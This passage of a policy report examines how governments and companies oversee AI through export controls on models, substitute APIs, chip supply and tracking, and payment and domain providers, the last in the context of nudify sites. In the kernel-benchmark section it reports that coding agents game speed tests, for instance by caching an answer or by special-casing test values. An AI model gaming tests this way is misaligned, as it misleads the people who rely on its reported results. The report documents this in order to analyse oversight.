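The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export. But people who use Fable send questions and get answers without ever seeing its weights or source code. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it took the view that a technology isn't released just because someone could access it.

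Commerce also cited a provision on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country. A customer sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

If the withdrawal was meant to keep the reported capability from foreigners, it achieved little, because they could get the same result from other models. It worked much better as pressure on Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

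The pressure seems to have reached other companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). The framework is hard to evaluate while it remains unpublished, and companies outside the first few may not know what the government expects of them.

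The framework also leaves out open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Which parts of an API can somebody replace?

The interface is the easiest part of a cloud service to copy, and developers were copying interfaces long before coding agents existed. Several storage companies accept requests written for Amazon's S3, and many model providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. Free programs also let anyone serve an open-weight model through that same interface. A developer may therefore need only a few minutes to switch model providers, and then longer to find out where the new model behaves differently.

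The interface gives access to a trained model and the machines that run it, and a coding agent can't produce either by writing code. In the code-share formula, *s* is very small for a provider that has to train its own model. But most people who lose access move to another existing provider rather than build one.

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Within days, Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with their own models, offered free usage and help switching. Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's models, said nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China. Developers who switched could do so almost immediately, though probably to a model that was weaker at the time, and OpenAI could no longer see their requests.

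| Substitute | What the user has to accept | Who can still observe or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Setup work and hourly fees | The computing provider, in outline |
| Open-weight model from a hosting service | A somewhat weaker model | The hosting service |
| A foreign company's own model | Foreign law and possible surveillance | The foreign company and its government |
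| The original model through a reseller | The reseller's price and rules | The reseller, and the model's owner if their contract allows it |

In three of the four rows, a company still handles every request, so an overseer may regain some leverage by approaching that company. This works if the company is in a friendly country and expects to stay in business. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Fifteen of Ansari's twenty controls already have commercial versions, but he rates none as adequate when a capable state runs the model itself.

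A company can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says firms in "authoritarian countries" have attempted this on a large scale with Claude. Anthropic now diverts requests that look like such attempts to a weaker model.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had put the gap at about a year. Sceptics' rating of Kimi K3 on its release in July 2026 suggests a gap of roughly half a year. The three figures come from different methods, so they don't form a trend. A gap of a few months to half a year seems a fair estimate for general ability.

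An average can hide large differences between tasks. Open-weight models did far worse than the best hosted ones at rebuilding software in Zero2Repo and ViBench 2.0, but matched them on the flaws in the Amazon report. An overseer who worries about one capability should measure the gap on that capability, because a general index may overstate or understate it by months.

The starting date also matters. A model half a year behind the best *public* model could be considerably further behind Mythos Preview, which the public never got. Restricting the strongest version thus lengthens the overseer's lead as long as the restriction holds, and the public comparisons don't capture this.

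Customers could leave over price even without a takedown. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8 and $40. A task that uses 2 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens would cost $45 at the first price and $36 at the second. Closed models are getting cheaper too, so open-weight models aren't necessarily the cheaper option.

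In Zero2Repo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved nearly half as many projects as GPT-6 Astra for about a twenty-fourth of the cost, though Kimi K3 was not good value. Customers therefore have good reason to switch to a cheap model for easy tasks and to stay with a provider that can monitor them for the hardest ones. This helps an overseer who cares mainly about the most advanced uses. It helps much less against fraud or harassment, which require only a mediocre model.

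### When another country controls the service

Governments outside the United States have to consider that the same controls could be used against them. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied ever suspending services to the court, but confirmed that it had been in touch with the court during the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The court kept using Microsoft's software, so the often-repeated story that Microsoft cut off the whole court is wrong.

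Two months later Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's staff lost their email and Teams accounts. The company moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft, which restored the services after about a week. An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian firm that was breaking no Indian law, which shows that several governments may have influence over one supplier.

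Neither case involved code that was hard to write. Free office software has existed for decades, and European governments have tried to move to it before. Munich decided in 2003 to replace Windows with Linux and had moved about 15,000 computers by 2013, but in 2017 the city council voted to go back. The project's difficulties included incompatible documents, specialist programs that needed Windows, and a change of political leadership.

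The newer moves mostly reuse existing software too. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to switch to openDesk, a German package of open-source programs. Denmark's digital ministry announced a move to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. France told its officials in January 2026 to replace Zoom and Teams with Visio, a state-run video service, by 2027. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein went furthest, moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's system by October 2025. It expected to spend €9 million in 2026 on the changeover and on improving the free programs, and estimated its licence savings at more than €15 million.

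Most of these decisions came before agents could do much of the work, so cheaper software development can't explain them. Agents probably do make the next moves cheaper, because they can help an office that leaves Microsoft convert old spreadsheets full of small programs and adapt the specialist systems connected to them. Anthropic cites a large example of such work from the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had taken a day to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team over two months. That is a customer's report in a launch announcement, and Stripe has excellent engineers and tests, which a town hall lacks.

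Suppose, for illustration, that programming made up a third of Schleswig-Holstein's €9 million bill. Free code would then reduce the bill to €6 million, because the state would still have to move its email, train its staff and answer their calls for help. Agents have made writing code cheaper, but the other work has changed little.

A European ministry can replace Microsoft Office with a free program of similar quality, but it can't replace an advanced AI model such as Fable 5 with an equally good one that it controls. When the models became unavailable on 12 June, foreign customers could only switch to Anthropic's older models, another American company's models or open-weight models. Stratfor warned that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors. The restrictions also give allied governments a reason to pay for alternatives they would otherwise consider too expensive, as one would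 expect from Farrell and Newman's remarks about overuse.

### How long the head start lasts

An API gives an overseer time between the release of a dangerous capability and the day when people can get it without a provider's supervision. Let *L* be the lag before a substitute reaches the same level, *E* the period of early access before release, and *D* the time that the overseer needs to recognise the danger. The time left to prepare is

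*L* + *E* − *D*

With a lag of six months, one month of early access (*E*) and two months to recognise the danger (*D*), five months remain. With a lag of three months, only two remain. Early testing adds to *E* and may also shorten *D*. A jailbreak that works widely or a theft of the weights can end the head start early.

For simple tasks such as finding the flaws in the Amazon report, *L* is zero or negative, so restricting one company's API gains no time. For long, difficult hacking operations, the head start is probably several months, and longer if the provider limits the full capability to verified users. The head start for dangerous biology work may be similar, but published comparisons provide much less evidence on how open-weight models perform there. An overseer should test each new open-weight model on the dangerous task, because the head start ends when one of them can do it,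 regardless of its general ranking.

The value of a few months depends on what people can do with them. Glasswing's partners had about two months with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. A software company can find and repair many flaws in that time, and each repair still protects users after attackers get an equally good model. Hospitals and small firms that install updates late would need longer. A few months help much less against threats such as convincing fake messages, where there is no flaw to repair.

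## Chips, data centres and the software tied to them

Someone who replaces a hosted model with an open-weight copy still needs chips to run it, and would need far more to train a new model. Governments can therefore influence who builds and runs AI by tracking, steering or withholding computing power. Researchers call this compute governance.

### Why chips are hard to replace

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, was the first full statement of the case for governing AI through computing power. The case rests on four properties of computing power. Large AI jobs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is easy to measure. A few companies dominate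 several steps of chip production, including design, manufacturing and the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An older Epoch AI figure, a doubling every seven months since 2022, describes total capacity rather than new sales. If total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year-old inventory misses more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power.

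According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The gap in chip production is even wider when measured by computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are much more powerful. Measured in H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

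Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The rest depend on foreign stockpiles, smuggled parts or a slower kind of memory.

### Counting chips from satellite images

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) show how outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity without entering it. They bought satellite images of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units on and around each building. The type and size of the units indicate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Blurred fan blades and water vapour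 showed which buildings were running.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were in the buildings. Their estimate for Horinger is about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The method can distinguish a very large site from a moderately large one, but it can't show who uses the chips or for what.

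Even with 7 percent of the leader's capacity, Horinger could be large enough to train a model that the EU's AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The presumption applies when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each H100-equivalent did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an illustrative rate, a training run at Horinger would pass that threshold in under four days. Whether its chips could work together well enough to sustain that rate depends on software.

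### CUDA and the code that runs on chips

Nvidia's control over AI hardware comes partly from CUDA, the programming system for its chips. A developer usually writes a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. For each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, the framework calls a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. The kernel controls how data moves through the chip's memory, and a badly written one leaves most of the chip idle.

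Programmers have been writing kernels for Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, so a company that buys another maker's chips has to find or write replacements for a huge amount of code. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, also needs new kernels whenever a model introduces a new operation, and that people can't write them by hand fast enough.

Kernels suit coding agents unusually well because they are short and an agent can check its work by comparing a new kernel's output and speed with those of an existing one. Programmers could translate CUDA code before agents existed, most easily for AMD's chips, because AMD made its own system resemble CUDA.

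*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 minutes to write each of 210 kernels for an Nvidia chip. Claude Code, running the now outdated Opus 4.6, got 87 percent right, but the correct ones ran at 0.78 times the speed of the originals. Compared with Nvidia's most carefully tuned library, they ran about half as fast. The study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that average price, the 5 million tokens that specialised agents needed per working kernel would cost about $7.

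Agents did far worse on chips that appear in less public code. AutoKernel, an agent specialised for kernels, dropped from 87 percent correct on Nvidia to 25 percent on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tested a CUDA-oriented agent on 53 operations for Huawei's Ascend chips, and the agent completed none of them. KOPE, an agent that saves what it learns on Ascend and reuses it, passed 74 to 85 percent of the test cases, depending on the model. In *AscendCraft* (2026), a model first wrote each kernel in a simpler language and then translated it in stages.

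In November, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reported that the agent KernelSeek wrote attention kernels that run faster than FlashAttention on two generations of Nvidia chips. Attention is the central operation in language models, and FlashAttention is the standard set of kernels for it, which experts have spent years tuning.

| Agent | Chip | Correct | Speed compared with existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
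| Claude Code | Nvidia | 87% of 210 operations | 0.78 times |
| AutoKernel | Nvidia | 87% of 110 operations | about equal |
| AutoKernel | Iluvatar CoreX | 25% of 110 operations | not given here |
| CUDA-oriented agent | Huawei Ascend | 9–15% of test cases | too few to judge |
| KOPE | Huawei Ascend | 74–85% of test cases | not given here |
| Claude Sonnet 4, writing directly | Huawei Ascend | 13% | not given here |
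| AscendCraft | Huawei Ascend | 90.4% of 52 kernels | not given here |
| KernelSeek | Nvidia Hopper | all 182 scenarios | 1.16 times FlashAttention-3 |
| KernelSeek | Nvidia Blackwell | all 154 scenarios that ran | 1.46 times FlashAttention-4 |

The tests differ too much to rank the agents. On Ascend, agents given chip-specific help did far better than those without it, which suggests that the unaided agents mostly lacked knowledge of the hardware, which people can collect and share. KernelSeek's results show that agents also improve Nvidia's own software, though its lead shrinks to 1.10 and 1.07 times against the fastest code available instead of FlashAttention. So a rival gains on Nvidia only if agents help it more than they help Nvidia.

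Claimed speedups need careful checking because agents often cheat when asked to write fast kernels. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a kernel that computed its answer once and then returned the saved copy. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that models often wrote shortcuts that worked only for particular test values, and that the reported gains depended heavily on the baseline. Kernels that compile may also be wrong. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 64.2 percent of one agent's kernels compiled but only 10.8 percent were correct.

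### DeepSeek's service on Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. DeepSeek's own figures, given in the news site ifeng's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), are for a system handling a large volume of real traffic, with requests averaging about 98,000 tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second.

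Each chip took in 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2 percent of them repeated earlier input whose results the system had stored. Excluding those, the rate was 26,030. Storing results is normal practice, so the service is as fast as DeepSeek describes, but the larger number is a poor measure of the chip itself.

DeepSeek's release of its inference code helps other companies more than keeping the code private would have. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) writes that developers had long tuned inference software for Nvidia's CUDA, which made adapting it to Huawei's Ascend chips slow and costly. DeepSeek has now done much of that work, and anyone can copy it. It is not known how much of the code AI agents wrote.

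Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run models rather than train them (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Dependence on CUDA has therefore fallen considerably for running models but, as far as public evidence shows, less for training the largest ones.

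Better software can get more work out of Huawei's existing chips, but it can't add chips. If agents doubled the useful work from every Ascend chip, Huawei's 2026 output would rise from under 4 percent of Nvidia's to under 8 percent. Epoch AI notes that the software for running a model can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware, so a badly run Ascend cluster could far more than double its output. But Nvidia's customers can use the same agents, so these gains may not narrow the gap.

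### Chip-design software

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and checks the layout for errors. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of it, both in China and elsewhere. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told them they needed a licence to sell it to Chinese customers. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce. The restriction lasted about six weeks, which was too short to show whether Chinese designers could have managed without the tools.

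A replacement for a chip design tool needs a lot of difficult code and also data from a chip factory. An AI agent can rewrite the program, but it can't measure the factory's transistors to get that data. Each factory gives its customers a design kit, which is a set of files describing how its transistors behave and how close together its machines can print them. The factory also certifies design tools after comparing their predictions with real chips. A mistake found after production can waste months and tens of millions of dollars, so few companies would risk an advanced chip on an uncertified tool.

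This protects American suppliers less when the factory is Chinese, because it can share its design kits with local toolmakers. In March 2023, before coding agents were very useful, Huawei announced that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, several generations behind the most advanced chips.

Evidence of AI-assisted replacements is limited and mostly concerns components. In 2025 an Nvidia team had agents improve open-source SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Chip designers use them to verify circuits. The team reported that the agents' versions beat the winners of that year's SAT solver competition. A computer can check a solver's answers, so the agents could measure the effect of every change they made. Agents will probably help least with the software that predicts how a finished chip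 will behave, because engineers can check its predictions only against real chips.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Chip controls can also lose force without anyone getting more chips, because the same task takes less computing each year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If something costs *P* now, then after *t* years it costs

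*P*/13<sup>*t*</sup>

A job that costs $1,000,000 today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two, with the price halving about every 14 weeks.

This is the price of using models at a fixed level of capability, and it excludes training. The most capable new models may stay expensive to run, and training them still takes very large numbers of chips.

The trend matters a great deal for a fixed danger, though. Bogaart and colleagues summarise a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. If the average trend held for this task, each attack would cost about $77 a year later. A particular task may not follow the average, as with the lag of open-weight models. At either price, an attacker needs too few chips for export controls to matter.

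Chip counts also understate growth in the capacity to run agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Smuggling

Critics of export controls point out that chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle. Huawei has relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip that found processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

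Epoch AI replies with a deliberately extreme case. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's that year. This reply is convincing if the aim is to preserve an American lead, but much weaker if the aim is to keep China below some absolute level, because 11 percent would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

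### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, the gap that the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China can access over the internet at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year, though it measures access rather than production.

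Overseers have more options when chips are rented than when they are smuggled, because a cloud provider can check the customer and close the account. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November the US government and American AI companies acted at the same time against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of American models' answers. It is too early to know how well this has worked.

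### Training spread over many sites

Developers can split a model's training across chips in several places, which makes satellite images less useful. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model with contributors on three continents, though the model was tiny compared with the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei campus's power at 170 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a site with 1,000 such chips would need only 1.5 megawatts and could easily pass for an ordinary data centre.

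But spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, and it usually slows the work because data has to travel farther. The suppliers' sales records would still show who bought the chips. If training across many sites becomes practical at large scale, overseers will have to rely more on tracking chips from the factory and less on finding large buildings.

### Legal and political limits

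Laws based on training computation cover only part of the problem. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold, which is in force, and the revoked US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations impose no duties on those who run a finished model. A developer can improve a model's answers without extra training by using more computation each time it runs. Ansari therefore treats the thresholds as a useful first screen. Closer monitoring of how people use models would fill the gap but raise more serious privacy concerns.

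Governments can also loosen export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A single licensing decision could therefore matter more than years of progress in coding agents.

The US and Chinese governments have both recently restricted such sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, US regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeyed both would have almost nowhere to use the chips. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

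The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve CANN, the software for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which AI developers expose faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and more developers switch to its chips. The cycle has barely begun, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. But each year of controls gives Huawei more customers who rely on its software.

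### Checks built into chips

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules themselves, so that oversight continues after the chips are sold. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

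The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks on advanced chips that need an export licence. Nvidia objected to hidden controls that August, arguing that built-in "kill switches" would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged tracking features in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that the chip had them. By December 2025, Nvidia had nevertheless developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were.

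A location check would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia passes the check whoever is using it. More ambitious designs would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or would record how much training it had done. These designs need hardware that a determined owner with physical access can't tamper with, and they would probably take years to develop and test.

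Any check can start only with new chips, or with recent ones that can accept the software. Within about two years of manufacturers adopting a check, it could cover most computing power, because the total is growing so fast. But older chips would remain useful for years, especially for tasks whose price keeps falling. Part of any check is software, and agents that are good at finding flaws could find some in it. Writing code would not, however, let an agent recreate a secret key stored in the chip.

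## Payments, domain names, identity checks and legal liability

When Apple removes a nudify app, the developer can offer the same tool as a website, without an app store. The website still needs a domain name and a hosting company. If the developer charges for the tool, they also need a way to collect payments. A court may also be able to find the person who runs the site.

### How card networks set the rules

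Visa and Mastercard seldom deal with merchants directly. A merchant contracts with a bank that belongs to the card networks, usually through a processor such as Stripe. Under Stripe's *Cross River Bank Acquirer Terms*, for example, the bank authorises a merchant to accept Visa and Mastercard, and Stripe judges whether the merchant is eligible. The networks write rules for the banks and can fine a bank whose merchants break them, so banks and processors pass the rules on to merchants. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants whose banks closed their accounts for reasons such as fraud. Other banks check the list before accepting a merchant, and an entry stays on it for five years.

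This arrangement makes processors cautious. Suppose a processor earns $30,000 a year from a store's adult games and sees a 1 percent chance that they will cost it $5 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss is $50,000, so the processor does better by refusing the games, even though it is 99 percent sure that nothing will go wrong. (These figures are illustrative.)

### Civitai loses its card processor

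In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose card payments, according to Civitai (2025). In April, Civitai tried to satisfy them with a narrower ban, which covered depictions of incest and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor left anyway on 22 May, a day earlier than planned. The next day, Civitai also banned models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai had promised in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would return the next month. They returned after nearly five months, and only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content.

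In the meantime, Civitai sold its credits for gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of buyers fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments probably caused most, but not all, of the fall. Civitai had urged users to stock up in May, so some people who didn't buy in September had already bought credits, and the ban on models of real people may have driven others away.

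Civitai kept sexual content on its main site but stopped letting people pay for it with the free credits they earned there. In April 2026 it moved its full catalogue and adult community to another site, civitai.red, which takes only cryptocurrency, according to a competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that a model can have the same files on both sites but a different description on each, and that Civitai checks the civitai.com description for mature content.

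The shop therefore carried less of the content the payment companies objected to, but the adult models remained available to people willing to pay in cryptocurrency. Many of the banned models of real people reappeared on Hugging Face. A rival, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, so users had fewer easy alternatives.

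Better software mainly helped Civitai meet payment processors' conditions. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a post on Civitai's site, describes a new moderation tool that let staff spend hours adding the content categories processors wanted, instead of the weeks of engineering the old system would have needed. According to the post, being able to make such changes quickly won Stripe's approval for Civitai Green.

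Civitai has also announced software that would let anyone run a similar community. Coding agents make such software easier to write, but any community that sells something will still need a payment company. Card networks have no power over a community that charges nothing.

### Steam and itch.io

On 11 July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published a letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving platforms that host games about rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned some adult content four days later and blamed payment companies' rules. On 23 July itch.io, a store for independent games, hid every game marked as adult, according to 404 Media.

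itch.io went further than Steam because it knew less about its own stock. *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the store's statement, explains that Steam approves each page before publication and so could pick out particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which has more than 2 million pages, and the store didn't trust developers' own labels enough to search by them. It also had less bargaining power as a small company. Losing PayPal would have stopped payouts to many developers, including some who had never made an adult game.

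On 31 July itch.io began restoring free adult games but not paid ones, according to The A.V. Club's *itch.io is Reindexing Free Adult NSFW Content*. Stripe had told the store that it would not support "content designed for sexual gratification", according to Notebookcheck. Customers could still download most games they had already bought. An AI agent could build a copy of itch.io's website quickly, but the copy's operator would have to apply to the same payment companies under the same rules.

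Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denies that the company evaluated any game or required restrictions, and says that its network allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that Mastercard had spoken to processors and banks, and that the processors then cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a network can influence what a store sells without evaluating any game. This indirect influence makes it hard for a developer to find out whom to appeal to.

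### Domain names, hosting and sign-in

A domain name is a website's address, such as example.com. A registrar sells it, and a domain registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Either can disable the name. Many sites use a content-delivery network, a group of servers that sends pages to visitors quickly and absorbs attacks. Some sites let visitors log in with a Google account instead of making a new password.

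In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 nudify websites for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 offered Google sign-in. The findings became public in July. Later that year, Indicator (2025) found that five of ten leading sites still used Cloudflare and six still offered Google sign-in. Their combined traffic had risen 4 percent in six months.

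ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) surveyed 181 sites in March 2026. (ISD is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group.)

| Company | What it supplies | Share of the 181 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Content delivery and protection from attacks | 58% |
| Google | Certificates that secure the connection | 58% |
| Namecheap | Domain names | 36% |
| Let's Encrypt | Certificates | 31% |
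| Vercel | Hosting | 16% |

A supplier with a large share can still be easy to replace. Namecheap has many competitors that sell the same product for about $10 a year, and ISD notes that the tools these sites use let their operators move quickly. ISD therefore expects that a lasting effect would require several suppliers to act together. It also sees no sign that these companies know what the sites do with their services, though after Indicator's reports it is harder to believe that the largest ones don't know.

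When several suppliers dropped the forum 8chan in 2019, it took about three months to return, under a new name. Cloudflare acted first, in August, after a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso had posted his manifesto on the forum. The delay came from finding companies willing to serve 8chan. It already had its software, so cheaper code would hardly have shortened the delay.

A new address also has to reach the old visitors. Of 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's sample over three months, 52.5 percent were direct, which mostly means that people typed the address or had saved it. Another 25 percent came from unpaid search results. A site that loses its name loses many of those visitors until they find the new one, though some operators already run several sites. (The 161 million probably includes much innocent use, because ISD counted general face-swapping and image-editing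 tools that lacked safeguards.)

Google could withdraw its sign-in button from a site without affecting the site's address. Customers would then have to create a password. This is a minor inconvenience for most people but might discourage some casual users, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Certificates and recognised identity

A website's certificate links its name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and browsers come with a list of the authorities they accept. Anyone can set up an authority with free software in a few minutes, and its signatures will be mathematically as sound as Google's. But the new authority is not on the list, so browsers will warn anyone who visits a site whose certificate it signed.

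In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google, to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Its software could still sign certificates, but customers had no reason to buy them because browsers no longer accepted them.

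In 2022 foreign certificate authorities stopped serving sanctioned Russian banks, so the Russian government set up its own authority. Yandex's browser accepted the new certificates, but Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not. The government could easily copy the software for issuing certificates, but it had no power over browser makers abroad.

Certificates are still a poor way to act against nudify sites. Google and Let's Encrypt issue them automatically and for free, checking only that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt has argued since 2015 that certificate authorities are badly placed to judge a website's content. A certificate shows only that a visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, not who owns the site or whether it is lawful.

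Verified accounts can provide more information, depending on what the verifier checks. Google's new programme for Android developers requires proof of identity. X's blue badge mainly shows that the account pays for a subscription, and X sold one to a popular nudify service, according to Indicator. A developer who copied Google's verification software would gain nothing, because Android phones check for registration with Google.

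Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a real and distinct person without giving their name. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which websites could not use to track them. A website could then limit each person to one account. If people sold their credentials for, say, $30 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $30,000 no matter how cheaply an agent could run them.

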